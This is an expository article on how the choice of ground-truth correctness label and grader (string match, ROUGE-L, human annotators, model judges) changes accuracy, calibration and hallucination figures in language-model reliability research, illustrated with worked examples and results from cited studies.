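# How the choice of ground-truth label shapes conclusions in reliability research

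## What a correctness label is and what is computed from it

Reliability research on language models measures how often a model's answers are right and how well the model's confidence, or some other signal, separates right answers from wrong ones. Both measurements need a ground-truth label, a verdict on each answer that is usually "correct" or "incorrect". The label comes from a grader, which can be a rule that compares strings of text, a person, or a model judge, meaning a second language model prompted to decide whether the answer is correct.

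Graders can disagree even about easy questions. Suppose a dataset contains the question "Who wrote the novel *Frankenstein*?" and lists "Mary Shelley" as the reference answer, the text that counts as correct. Five models reply. The first gives only the name, and the second puts it in a sentence. The third adds that Shelley published the book anonymously in 1818, which is true. The fourth says the same but gives the year as 1848, which is false. The fifth declines to answer, which researchers call an abstention.

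The simplest grader, exact match, lowercases the answer and the reference and marks the answer correct only if the two are identical. ROUGE-L scores their word overlap from 0 to 1, and extra words lower the score. Here the score is 1 for the bare name, 0.44 for the sentence, 0.40 for each answer with a date, and 0 for the abstention. The researcher then picks a cut-off score to separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

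Other graders apply a criterion stated in words. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, distinguish two such criteria. Under reference support, which they call "reference faithfulness", an answer is correct only if the reference supports every claim in it. Under factual correctness, an answer fails only if it contradicts the reference or states something false. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, had people label an answer correct if it contained a reference answer. Annotators did not need to check other claims unless they were nonsensical, and refusals counted as incorrect.

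| Answer | Exact match | ROUGE-L above 0.5 | ROUGE-L above 0.3 | Reference support | Factual correctness | Ilia and Aziz's human rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary Shelley | correct | correct | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| The author of Frankenstein is Mary Shelley | incorrect | incorrect | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| Mary Shelley, who published it anonymously in 1818 | incorrect | incorrect | correct | incorrect | correct | correct |
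| Mary Shelley, who published it anonymously in 1848 | incorrect | incorrect | correct | incorrect | incorrect | correct |
| I don't know | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect | no claim to check | no claim to check | incorrect |
| **Share correct** | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

Every grader in the table applies its own rule correctly, yet the accuracy of the same five answers ranges from 20% to 80%. Using a human grader does not guarantee a factual label, because a human following Ilia and Aziz's rules would mark the wrong date as correct.

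The abstention is hard to label under any rule. It makes no claim about the novel, so it isn't a hallucination under either definition from Valjakka and colleagues, yet nobody would call it correct. Ilia and Aziz mark it incorrect. Annotators for *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, mark "I don't know" as "no hallucination". Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, give abstentions no label, which removed 37 of 180 test answers from their main comparison.

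### From answer to statistic

In most studies of this kind, researchers have a model answer questions from a dataset that includes reference answers, such as the trivia dataset TriviaQA. A grader then labels each answer 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, write the grader as a function that takes the question, the reference answer and the model's answer and returns the label. Each answer also gets a separate score, such as the model's stated confidence. The researchers then pair each score with its label and compute a statistic from the pairs, as Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) describe in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. Because the statistic is computed only from scores and labels, it doesn't show whether a 0 stood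 for a wrong answer or for a right one in unfamiliar wording.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) writes *h* for whether an answer is actually correct and *ĥ* for the grader's verdict, and puts the same hat on any statistic computed from *ĥ*. According to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), however, researchers commonly report the raw share of answers that a model judge marks correct, which would be 100% for every model if the judge passed everything.

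Researchers rarely check the grader. Ilia and Aziz reviewed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation and counted 61 with automated grading, of which 14 compared the grader with people. The 61 are all the papers except the six with human labels, so they include seven whose grader Ilia and Aziz could not identify. The other 47, as far as a reader can tell, use the grader's labels as ground truth without comparing them with human judgments.

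### The statistics, on four answers

For example, four answers to four questions might have stated confidences of 0.95, 0.85, 0.65 and 0.55, with only the third answer wrong.

*Accuracy* is the share of answers labeled "correct", here 75%. The *hallucination rate* is the share of responses labeled as containing false or unsupported content, here 25%. The two need not add up to 100%. In the *Frankenstein* example, under factual correctness, accuracy is 60% and one response in five contains a falsehood. The hallucination rate is then 20%, or 25% if the denominator excludes the abstention, so a hallucination rate is hard to interpret without a stated denominator.

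*Calibration* is agreement between confidence and accuracy: of the answers that a model gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be right. (Some authors, Kang and colleagues among them, also use the word for rescaling raw scores to lie between 0 and 1.) The usual measure is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. The researcher sorts answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

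$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

With two groups of two, the higher-confidence pair has mean confidence 0.90 and accuracy 1, and the lower-confidence pair has mean confidence 0.60 and accuracy 0.5. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10 in both pairs, so the ECE is 0.10.

The *Brier score* is computed without the grouping. It is the mean squared difference between each confidence and its 0/1 label, and lower is better. Here the squared differences are 0.0025, 0.0225, 0.4225 and 0.2025, and their mean is about 0.16. Most of the total comes from the wrong answer given with confidence 0.65.

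*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The example has three such pairs, and the correct answer has the better score in two of them, so AUROC is 0.67. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, halving every confidence would worsen the calibration without changing AUROC.

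Now suppose the grader makes only one mistake, marking the first answer wrong because its wording differs from the reference, even though the answer is correct.

| Statistic | Right labels | First answer wrongly marked incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75% | 50% |
| Hallucination rate | 25% | 50% |
| ECE | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| AUROC | 0.67 | 0.25 |

The model and its confidence are the same in both columns, but in the second it looks overconfident, and its confidence seems to rank answers worse than chance. One error has a large effect when there are only four answers, but the same problem occurs in real studies. A correct, confident answer with a wrong label looks exactly like the overconfidence these studies are trying to measure. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), exact match marked an answer wrong because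 one text had "Hazell" and the other "James Hazell". In another case, the reference answer wrongly gave the tennis player Jimmy Connors ten Grand Slam titles, while the model had correctly said eight. Fixing such cases raised measured accuracy by four points for one model and three for the other, and made both look considerably better calibrated.

*Cohen's kappa* measures agreement between two labellers, for instance two people, or a person and a grader. Raw agreement overstates how well they agree, because two labellers who both say "correct" most of the time will often agree by chance. Suppose two people label ten answers, each marks seven correct, and they agree on eight. Chance alone would produce agreement on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of answers. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which gives (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52.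 Even careful people do not reach a kappa of 1. Pairs of annotators reached 0.81 in the study by Valjakka and colleagues, 0.74 in that of Feng and colleagues, and 0.88 and 0.75 on the two sets that Ilia and Aziz double-checked.

Papers in this literature often test two kinds of tool. A *hallucination detector* scores how likely an answer is to be wrong without using the reference answer. Semantic entropy, a well-known detector, draws several answers to the same question, groups them by meaning and measures how scattered the groups are. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a label from a model's internal activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text. Santilli and colleagues, for example, fit a logistic regression to the activations at the final token of the answer. Researchers use the correctness label only to test a detector like semantic entropy, but Santilli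 and colleagues also needed it to train their probe, so they trained one version on ROUGE-L labels and another on a model judge's labels.

### False rejection and false acceptance

A grader that marks each answer correct or wrong can make two kinds of error. The false rejection rate *r* is the share of truly correct answers that it marks wrong, and the false acceptance rate *a* is the share of truly wrong answers that it marks correct. "Truly" means according to the labelling criterion the researcher intends, which in practice means careful human labels under that criterion. Lee and colleagues use the medical-testing terms sensitivity, which is 1 − *r*, and specificity, which is 1 − *a*.

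Feng and colleagues supply real values. People judged 115 of 141 answers correct and 26 wrong. Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 and accepted none of the 26, so *r* = 0.42 and *a* = 0. A looser rule, containment, passes any answer that has the reference somewhere inside it. It rejected only 19 correct answers but let in 2 wrong ones, so *r* = 0.17 and *a* = 0.08, the latter on a very small base. If θ is true accuracy, then

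measured accuracy = (1 − *r*) θ + *a* (1 − θ).

True accuracy was 82%. Exact match puts it at 48% and containment at 70%.

Reported accuracy can also be correct when some of the labels are wrong. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge that rejects 10% of correct answers (*r* = 0.1) and accepts 30% of incorrect ones (*a* = 0.3). This judge overstates accuracy for models whose true accuracy is below 75% and understates it for models above 75%. At exactly 75%, the two kinds of error cancel and the reported accuracy is correct, although 15% of the labels are wrong. The errors need not cancel in statistics that pair each label with a score, such as the Brier score or AUROC, because these depend on which answers are mislabeled.

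The choice of correctness label sometimes has little effect on the metrics computed from it. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports an audit of a model judge on 500 answers, with a manual review of the 214 that did not match a reference or a listed alias. The review found one clear false rejection, caused by a defective reference answer, and one borderline false acceptance of an answer with incorrect extra information. Correcting both changed a probe's AUROC from 0.9621 to 0.9624 and its Brier score from 0.0718 to 0.0715, and did not change its ECE. The review excluded the answers that matched, so the audit cannot give an error rate for the whole set.

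The meaning of "positive" varies between papers, so readers need to check it before comparing results. Ilia and Aziz count a correct answer as a positive, so a false positive is a false acceptance. Valjakka and colleagues count a hallucination as a positive, so a false positive is a false rejection. They report that GPT-5.4, acting as judge with a prompt based on reference support, made 144 false positives and no false negatives on 300 answers from Mistral-7B. The judge was therefore far too strict, but a reader using Ilia and Aziz's definition would conclude that it was far too lenient.

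Rates with the same name can also have different denominators. In the study by Feng and colleagues, exact match rejected 48 correct answers, which is 42% of all correct answers. This share is *r*. The appendix of Santilli and colleagues defines the false-negative rate as a share of the answers that the grader marked wrong, which would make it 65%. The corresponding formula in the appendix of Ilia and Aziz divides by all answers, which gives 34%.

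### Which labels published studies used

Three surveys show which graders researchers have used. Santilli and colleagues list those in eight recent papers on uncertainty. Four of the papers use ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.5, and two others try cut-offs from 0.1 to 1.0. The other graders listed include token F1 (another word-overlap score) with a cut-off of 0.3, similarity between sentence embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) with a cut-off of 0.9, and model judges. The surveys sometimes describe the same paper differently. For one by Qiu and Miikkulainen, Santilli and colleagues record the full range of ROUGE-L cut-offs, while Valjakka and colleagues record 0.3.

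Ielanskyi and colleagues tabulate the correctness labels used in 14 papers. Five used a ROUGE variant, five a model judge and three token F1, with some overlap. Two used human labels, one for translation and the other for fact verification. The table shows no human labels for the 11 papers on question answering. In one of these, a 2024 *Nature* paper on semantic entropy, Farquhar and colleagues did label claims in generated biographies by hand, as Valjakka and colleagues note.

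The largest and most recent count, by Ilia and Aziz, covers the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-processing papers, from 2020 to March 2026. Some papers used several graders, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Grader | Papers (of 67) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model judge | 26 | 38.8% |
| Word overlap (ROUGE, token F1 and similar) | 19 | 28.3% |
| Exact or fuzzy match | 14 | 20.9% |
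| Semantic similarity | 11 | 16.4% |
| Not identifiable | 7 | 10.4% |
| People | 6 | 9.0% |

AUROC was the most common statistic, used in 40 of the 67 papers. ECE was second, with 26, and the Brier score appeared in 10. Papers that shared a grader often used different settings. The ROUGE-L cut-offs include 0.5 and 0.7, and two papers used 0.3 for a ROUGE score. On the *Frankenstein* question, a ROUGE-L cut-off of 0.3 marks the sentence and both dated answers correct, while 0.5 and 0.7 mark all three incorrect.

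## Deciding what the label should record

Before choosing a grader, a researcher needs a labelling criterion, the rule for what counts as correct. Every grader applies some rule, and a researcher who hasn't chosen a criterion adopts the grader's by default. A ROUGE-L cut-off of 0.5, for example, makes "correct" mean roughly "short and worded like the reference", which is probably not what anyone wants to measure.

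### Reference support and factual correctness

Valjakka and colleagues write their two criteria as formulas. Let *R* be the dataset's reference answers and *C* the set of separate claims in a model's answer. *R* ⊨ *c* means that the reference gives enough evidence for claim *c*, and *R* ⊨ ¬*c* means that it contradicts *c*. Their formulas define a hallucination. Turned round, they give the conditions for passing:

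$$\text{passes on support}\iff R\models c\ \text{ for every } c\in C$$

$$\text{passes on correctness}\iff R\not\models\neg c\ \text{ and }\ c\text{ is true or too vague to check, for every } c\in C$$

A claim can be checked if it is specific, such as a date, a name or a number.

The two criteria differ because a reference can fail to support a claim without contradicting it. In the *Frankenstein* example, the bare name passes under both criteria, while a wrong name, or the right name with a false date, fails under both. Only the right name with a true date gets different labels. It fails on support, because the reference doesn't include the novel's publication date, but passes on correctness. As written, the formulas also give different labels to remarks too vague to check, such as "many readers admire it", which the reference doesn't support but which isn't a specific falsehood.

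If the references are accurate, they cannot support a false claim, so every answer that fails on factual correctness also fails on support. The hallucination rate measured by support is therefore at least as high as the rate measured by factual correctness. The difference is the share of answers that fail on support only because they add true or vague material that the reference does not support. It is close to zero for a model that gives two-word answers and can be very large for one that gives long answers.

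The factual criterion still relies on the reference, because under its first clause any answer that contradicts the reference fails, even when the reference is wrong. The model's correct answer that Jimmy Connors won eight Grand Slam titles would fail under both formulas because the reference gives ten.

### The same 900 answers under different prompts

To see how much the criterion matters, Valjakka and colleagues took 300 questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA (which requires combining several facts) and TruthfulQA (which invites popular misconceptions). Three small open-weight models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, answered every question, giving 900 answers. One annotator labelled all of them for factual correctness, starting from the reference and turning to Wikipedia or a web search when the reference did not settle a claim. By these labels, 38% of Gemma's answers, 45% of Llama's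 and 51% of Mistral's contained a hallucination. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers and agreed on 271, a kappa of 0.808. Agreement was lowest on TruthfulQA, at 0.69.

Seven model judges then labelled the same answers. One prompt used the support criterion, which defines a hallucination as any claim that the reference contradicts or does not support, and barred the judge from using outside knowledge. Another used the correctness criterion, specified that absence from the reference is not contradiction, and included a short decision tree. The table gives the results on Mistral's 300 answers, of which the annotator had passed 147 and failed 153.

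| Judge | Kappa, support prompt | False rejections / false acceptances | Kappa, correctness prompt | False rejections / false acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.021 | 144 / 0 | 0.619 | 40 / 17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.194 | 117 / 2 | 0.626 | 32 / 24 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.389 | 72 / 19 | 0.601 | 23 / 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.693 | 28 / 18 | 0.706 | 24 / 20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.378 | 60 / 33 | 0.496 | 15 / 61 |
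| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.213 | 89 / 28 | 0.428 | 34 / 52 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.278 | 65 / 43 | 0.218 | 2 / 117 |

With the support prompt, GPT-5.4 marked 297 of the 300 answers as failures. It agreed with the annotator on 52% of them, but two labellers with those failure rates would agree on 51% by chance, so kappa was almost zero. Anyone using these labels would have reported a hallucination rate of 99% for a model whose rate under the intended criterion was 51%. The correctness prompt removed most of this error. Kappa also rose on the other two models' answers, from 0.306 to 0.779 for Llama and from 0.240 to 0.766 for Gemma.

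Claude Opus 4.7's results barely changed on any of the three sets. Its labels were already close to the annotator's under the support prompt, even though that prompt told it to fail every unsupported claim. All these error counts use human labels for factual correctness, and nobody labelled the answers under the support criterion, so the counts don't show that Claude is the better judge. GPT-5.4 may have followed the support prompt more literally, in which case it might be the better choice for a researcher who wants support labels. The difference between the models does show that two strong judges can apply different criteria when given identical instructions, so quoting the prompt in a paper does not fully specify the label.

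Llama-3-8B made the opposite error. Under the correctness prompt, it accepted 117 of the 153 Mistral answers that contained a hallucination. Yet all seven judges, including Llama, had passed a check on six simple cases, which included a correct answer with a true extra detail and a correct answer with a false one, so passing a few simple cases is weak evidence that a judge will apply the rule to real answers.

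### Separating the criterion from the wording

The correctness prompt was also longer and more structured than the support prompt, so the improvement might have come from the decision tree. To check this, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a short correctness prompt and a support prompt with a decision tree, then ran all four prompts with GPT-5-mini on the 900 answers.

| Criterion in the prompt | Short prompt: kappa (false rejections) | Decision tree: kappa (false rejections) |
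|---|---|---|
| Reference support | 0.409 (266) | 0.305 (317) |
| Factual correctness | 0.714 (60) | 0.739 (56) |

Changing the criterion from support to correctness raised kappa by 0.31 with short prompts and by 0.43 with decision trees, and changed about a third of the labels. Adding a decision tree to the correctness prompt changed 4% of the labels and raised kappa by only 0.025, with a 95% interval of 0.000 to 0.053. Adding one to the support prompt lowered agreement, perhaps because the judge then applied the wrong criterion more consistently. A third, longer correctness prompt that gave special handling to references such as "unknown" brought no consistent gain for any judge.

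Kappa can also vary between runs with the same prompt and answers. GPT-5-mini's kappa on Llama's answers under the original correctness prompt was 0.756 in the main experiment and 0.811 in this rerun. Claude's small changes between prompts are no larger than this difference.

A further experiment tested whether extra detail causes the false rejections. GPT-5.6 Sol cut 140 answers that both annotators had passed down to their core answers, only by deleting words. People checked the shortened answers and discarded two. The average length of the remaining 138 fell from 48 words to 16. GPT-5-mini, with the support prompt, had wrongly failed 73 of the full answers (52.9%), but it failed only 32 of the shortened ones (23.2%). One answer that passed only after it was shortened had said that the River Yarra flows through Melbourne, "the capital of the Australian state of Victoria", where the reference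 was just "Melbourne".

Since the two versions of each answer differ only in the deleted words, the result is good evidence that elaboration causes many of the rejections. It doesn't cause all of them, because nearly a quarter of the short answers still failed. The experiment also used only one judge, and some of the deleted words were not factual detail. One of the ten published examples opened with "As a helpful and honest AI, I need to clarify that" before giving its answer.

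### Graders without a written criterion

String overlap and similarity scores also apply an unstated criterion. Valjakka and colleagues chose the cut-offs that best matched the human labels on the same answers being scored, an advantage no real study could have. ROUGE-L still reached a kappa of only 0.40 to 0.48. Its best cut-offs were between 0.03 and 0.07, about a tenth of the usual 0.5, because a long correct answer shares only a small part of its words with a short reference. At such a low cut-off, an answer can pass by sharing a word or two with the reference, so 197 of the 245 errors were false acceptances. Raising the cut-off reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of words instead of the words themselves, did about as well (0.39 to 0.49), with 128 false rejections and 127 false acceptances.

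The last baseline was an entailment model, a network trained to decide whether one text implies another. It passed an answer only if the reference implied it, which comes close to implementing the support formula directly. Its results were similar to GPT-5.4's under the support prompt. Kappa was at most 0.053, and 468 of its 474 errors were false rejections. Even with the best possible cut-off, kappa stayed between 0.22 and 0.40.

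These results come from three small models answering English questions with short references. Larger models may elaborate more or less, so the size of the effect could differ considerably. One person's labels serve as the ground truth, no second person settled doubtful cases, and the annotators did not record how often they had to look beyond the reference. In addition, 258 of the 900 answers hit a length limit and stopped mid-text, most of them on TruthfulQA. Under the correctness prompt, GPT-5.4's kappa was 0.79 on complete answers and 0.56 on truncated ones, while the second annotator's fell only from 0.83 to 0.75. The correctness prompt still did better on both groups for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-mini, so truncation does not explain the main result.

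### Human labels follow different instructions

Human judges follow instructions, and those instructions differ as much as the prompts given to model judges do. Calling a label "human-judged," as papers often do, is therefore not enough to establish what it records.

Santilli and colleagues collected four human labels for each of 450 answers. Annotators saw the question, the reference and the answer, and decided whether the answer meant the same as the reference. Under the guidelines, they had to ignore their own knowledge and do no research. They could accept extra information if it didn't change the meaning or introduce a contradiction. This criterion differs from both of those above. It is more lenient than reference support because unsupported details can pass, and it misses false details that the reference does not mention.

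By contrast, annotators for Feng and colleagues saw only the question and the answer, looked up the facts themselves and recorded a source for each label. They counted an answer as correct if it answered the question without a material factual error. The instructions for the paper's automatic grader define a material error as a falsehood about what was asked, which excludes errors in side details.

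Applying each set of written instructions to the same few answers shows how far apart "human" labels can be:

| Answer | Valjakka and colleagues | Santilli and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary Shelley, with the true date 1818 | pass | pass | pass |
| Mary Shelley, with the false date 1848 | fail | pass | pass, unless the date counts as material |
| Columbus, as the largest city in Ohio (the reference has Cleveland) | fail | fail | pass |
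| Where a river ends, when the question and reference also cover its source | pass | fail | fail |

The Ohio question comes from Feng and colleagues. The reference answer is out of date because Cleveland is no longer the state's largest city, so their annotators marked Columbus correct. The last row arises because Valjakka and colleagues were labelling hallucinations, and an answer can be incomplete without saying anything false. For the same reason, their annotators did not count refusals as hallucinations.

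Such disagreements are common enough to matter. Feng and colleagues drew their answers from EVOUNA, a public collection whose labels record whether each answer agrees with the reference answers. They estimate that about 30% of the answers labeled incorrect are factually correct, while only about 4% of those labeled correct are factually wrong. The first rate is higher because lists of reference answers go out of date or omit acceptable alternatives far more often than they include wrong answers.

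High agreement between annotators does not show which criterion they applied. In the study by Santilli and colleagues, pairs of annotators reached kappas of 0.83 to 0.86, the highest of the three studies, although they were forbidden to check whether anything was true. The lower overall kappa of 0.74 in the study by Feng and colleagues does not show that checking facts is harder than comparing texts. It is lower partly because they deliberately included many answers on which automatic graders had disagreed. Kappa was 0.50 on those answers and 0.85 on the randomly drawn ones.

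The equivalence instructions also complicate how Valjakka and colleagues classify earlier work. They count several well-known detector papers as using reference support because the graders compared answers only with references. One of these graders was a prompt from Farquhar and colleagues for checking whether an answer means the same as the expected one. Santilli and colleagues used the same prompt with a different judge and found good agreement with their annotators (kappas of 0.80 to 0.85). This suggests the prompt applies equivalence, which tolerates extra detail, rather than strict support. The evidence is weak, though, because the answers were single brief sentences with little room for extra detail.

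### Which criterion fits which study

Factual correctness fits research on whether a model gives people false information. A user who reads that *Frankenstein* appeared in 1848 has learned something false, even if the reference answer gives that date. It is also the most expensive criterion to apply, and its labels can become outdated because facts such as a city's rank change, as do the sources that annotators consult.

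Equivalence to the reference suits the narrower purpose of finding out whether the model could supply the particular fact requested. Anyone can repeat the labelling from the text alone, but the label is only as accurate as the reference list. Feng and colleagues, who argue for fact-based labels, acknowledge that matching is hard to improve on when the references are complete and current. A researcher could check a sample of references before relying on them.

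Reference support is the right target when the model is supposed to work from a source, as in summarisation or retrieval-augmented generation, where a model answers from documents found by a search. Suppose a model summarises a hospital letter that names a drug but no dose, and the model adds the usual dose. That dose may be correct for the drug in general but wrong for this patient. The sentence could pass if judged on factual correctness, but it fails if judged on support, as a doctor would want. An accurate summary of a mistaken letter passes on support, because the summary is meant to report what the letter says.

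Whether the label should record support depends on what the reference was for. A source document contains everything the model was supposed to use, so it is informative when a claim is missing from it. This doesn't hold for a reference answer in a trivia dataset, which is only a few words identifying the expected answer. Valjakka and colleagues make the same distinction and limit their criticism to short-reference questions. They ran no experiments on summaries or retrieved documents, so the case for labeling support in those settings rests on the purpose of the task.

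A study can record both whether the source supports a statement and whether the statement is true. Older work on summarisation separates statements that contradict the source from statements that only add to it, and an addition can be true or false. If annotators record support and truth separately, researchers can compute either rate later.

### One claim or a whole answer, one try or many

A label can cover the whole answer or each claim in it. All the labels above cover whole answers, and under the formulas a single false claim makes the answer fail, so longer answers are more likely to fail. If each claim is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, an answer with one claim is free of error 95% of the time, but an answer with ten claims only about 60% of the time. Long answers are also harder to label. With the correctness prompt, the three best judges in the study by Valjakka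 and colleagues disagreed with the annotator on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens (word pieces) and on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. Labelling each claim separately stops one false claim from failing a whole answer and probably makes long answers easier to label. Researchers must still decide whether a claim has to be supported or true to pass.

Binary labels also treat all errors alike, so a wrong author and a wrong publication year both count as failures. A graded label, such as a score in quarter steps from 0 to 1, can record partly right answers. The Brier score can use such labels directly, but standard AUROC needs two classes, so the researcher must again choose a threshold. Intermediate grades were also among the least repeatable when Feng and colleagues ran the same graders twice.

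Finally, a label usually records whether the model was right once, but a person who depends on a model may care more about whether it is right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) measures this difference with a benchmark of 544 prompts that people find easy, in 136 families of four related prompts. Given several tries, the 18 models tested could solve nearly every prompt, but they were often inconsistent across repeated tries and small variations of a prompt. The failures were concentrated in basic visual perception, where extra reasoning time helped little.

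Even a small error rate adds up when the label requires every answer to be right. If a model is right 97% of the time on each of four variants and its errors are independent, it gets all four right 89% of the time. A stated confidence therefore has to be compared with the label for the outcome it predicts. A confidence of 97% can be perfectly calibrated against labels for single tries but overconfident as a forecast of getting every variant right.

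Requiring consistency also magnifies the grader's mistakes. A grader that wrongly rejects 2% of correct answers at random lowers a perfect model's single-try accuracy by two points. If all four answers in a family must pass, the same grader fails almost 8% of the families that the model got entirely right.

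## Grading answers by string match, by people and by a model

Once a study has a labelling criterion, a grader must apply it to every answer. String rules are almost free and always give the same answer the same label, but they compare only wording. People and model judges can compare meaning and check facts, but they make other kinds of mistakes.

### How string rules score an answer

String graders usually start by normalising the answer and the references. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard method, which converts text to lower case and removes punctuation and articles. Exact match then marks an answer correct if it equals any of the references. Containment is looser and only requires a reference to appear anywhere in the answer.

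Token F1 gives partial credit. It treats each text as an unordered bag of words and counts the words they share. Precision is the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{shared words}}{\text{words in answer}+\text{words in reference}}$$

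When a question has several reference answers, the grader keeps the highest score. ROUGE-L uses the same formula but counts the words in the longest common subsequence instead of all shared words. This is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. ROUGE software normally keeps the articles "a", "an" and "the".

Suppose the question asks for the capital of Australia and the reference is "Canberra".

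| Answer | Exact match | Containment | Token F1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra. | correct | correct | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| It is Canberra | incorrect | correct | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The capital of Australia is Canberra | incorrect | correct | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Sydney, not Canberra | incorrect | correct | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The wrong answer in the last row scores higher than the correct full sentence because it is shorter. If token F1 and ROUGE-L both use a cut-off of 0.3, they also give the full sentence different labels, only because of the word "The".

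Differences in word order can also cause correct answers to be marked wrong. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023), the paper behind the EVOUNA collection, gives the example of a reference that reads "8 September 2010" and an answer that has "September 8, 2010". Exact match and containment both reject this correct answer. ROUGE-L gives an answer containing only the reordered date 0.67, because only two of the three words are in the same order as in the reference. It gives the same score to "8 September 2012", which is wrong. Token F1 separates the two, with 1.00 for the right date and 0.67 for the wrong one, but a cut-off of 0.5 would still pass both.

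Embedding methods compare numerical representations of texts rather than their words. SentenceBERT turns each text into a single vector and scores a pair by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. BERTScore, as Santilli and colleagues describe it, makes a vector for every token, pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text, and combines the similarities into precision, recall and F1. Both methods can recognise a paraphrase, but they measure similarity of meaning rather than correctness. "Sydney" and "Canberra" are fairly similar in meaning even when only one of them is the right answer.

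### How a threshold turns the score into a label

A ROUGE-L cut-off partly limits how long a correct answer can be. If a correct answer of *n* words contains a one-word reference, precision is 1/*n* and recall is 1, so the score is 2/(*n* + 1). Five words give 0.33 and six give 0.29. The common cut-off of 0.3 rejects every such answer of six words or more, and a cut-off of 0.5 rejects those of four or more.

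If an answer of *n* words repeats a *k*-word reference in full and in order, its score is 2*k*/(*n* + *k*). The table shows the longest correct answer that still reaches each cut-off.

| Words in reference | Cut-off 0.3 | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 words | 3 words | 1 word |
| 2 | 11 words | 6 words | 3 words |
| 3 | 17 words | 9 words | 5 words |

The top two rows matter most in practice, because Ielanskyi and colleagues found that most references in the common question-answering datasets have only one or two words. Santilli and colleagues, following an earlier study, asked their models for "a single brief but complete sentence". A complete sentence rarely has as few as three words, so at a threshold of 0.5 almost every correct answer to that prompt will fail against a one-word reference. Santilli and colleagues point out that researchers developed these metrics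 for systems trained on the dataset, whose answers had the same form as the references.

Small details of the rule can also change the label. A three-word answer containing the one-word reference scores exactly 0.5, so its label depends on whether the rule requires a score "above 0.5" or "at least 0.5". *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), which introduced semantic entropy, counts an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score is above 0.3, but the survey by Santilli and colleagues lists the paper's threshold as 0.5. Someone who reproduced the study from the survey would reject four- and five-word answers that the original accepted.

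Using ROUGE-L recall alone, without precision, avoids the length limit. Recall equals 1 whenever the whole reference appears in order, no matter how much text surrounds it. Santilli and colleagues required a recall of 1 and matched human labels more closely than with any other string or embedding rule they tried, though model judges did better. As with containment, bad answers can pass. If the reference is "Canberra", then "Sydney, not Canberra" passes, and so does a list of every city in Australia.

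Embedding scores also need a cut-off, and no value is the natural choice. Santilli and colleagues set the cut-off for BERTScore at 0.8 because that value agreed best with their annotators. For SentenceBERT they tried 0.9, which an earlier paper had used, and 0.4. Agreement with people changed sharply with the cut-off, and the best value differed between datasets. Some settings gave nearly every answer the same label, which left almost no agreement beyond chance.

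### What string matching missed in 2023

Kamalloo and colleagues measured the problem when language models were beginning to answer in sentences. They judged by hand the 1,490 distinct answers that 12 systems gave to 301 questions from NQ-open, a set of real Google queries. With no example answers in its prompt, InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by human judgment.

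With 64 example answers in the prompt, InstructGPT scored 33.9% by exact match and 75.8% by human judgment. The examples appear to add 21 points by exact match but only 4 by human judgment. Most of the apparent gain in exact match came from copying the format of the references. A system that searches Wikipedia ranked first by exact match, at 53.2%, but InstructGPT with examples ranked first by human judgment.

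People accepted 493 answers that exact match had rejected. About half gave a reference answer in different words, such as "B. R. Ambedkar" for "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar". Another 21% answered questions that had many valid answers, only some of which were in the reference list, and 15% were more or less specific than the reference, like "1960" for "July 4, 1960". The remaining 14% or so came from ambiguous questions and wrong references. A better text comparison can recover the paraphrases but would still reject a correct answer that the reference contradicts.

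### Nine graders on the same answers

In a much newer comparison, Feng and colleagues drew 998 answers from EVOUNA, one per question. The answers came from five older systems, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. Nine graders scored them all, and people then labelled 400 for factual correctness. Of these, 272 were correct, 112 were incorrect, and 16 were abstentions or impossible to decide.

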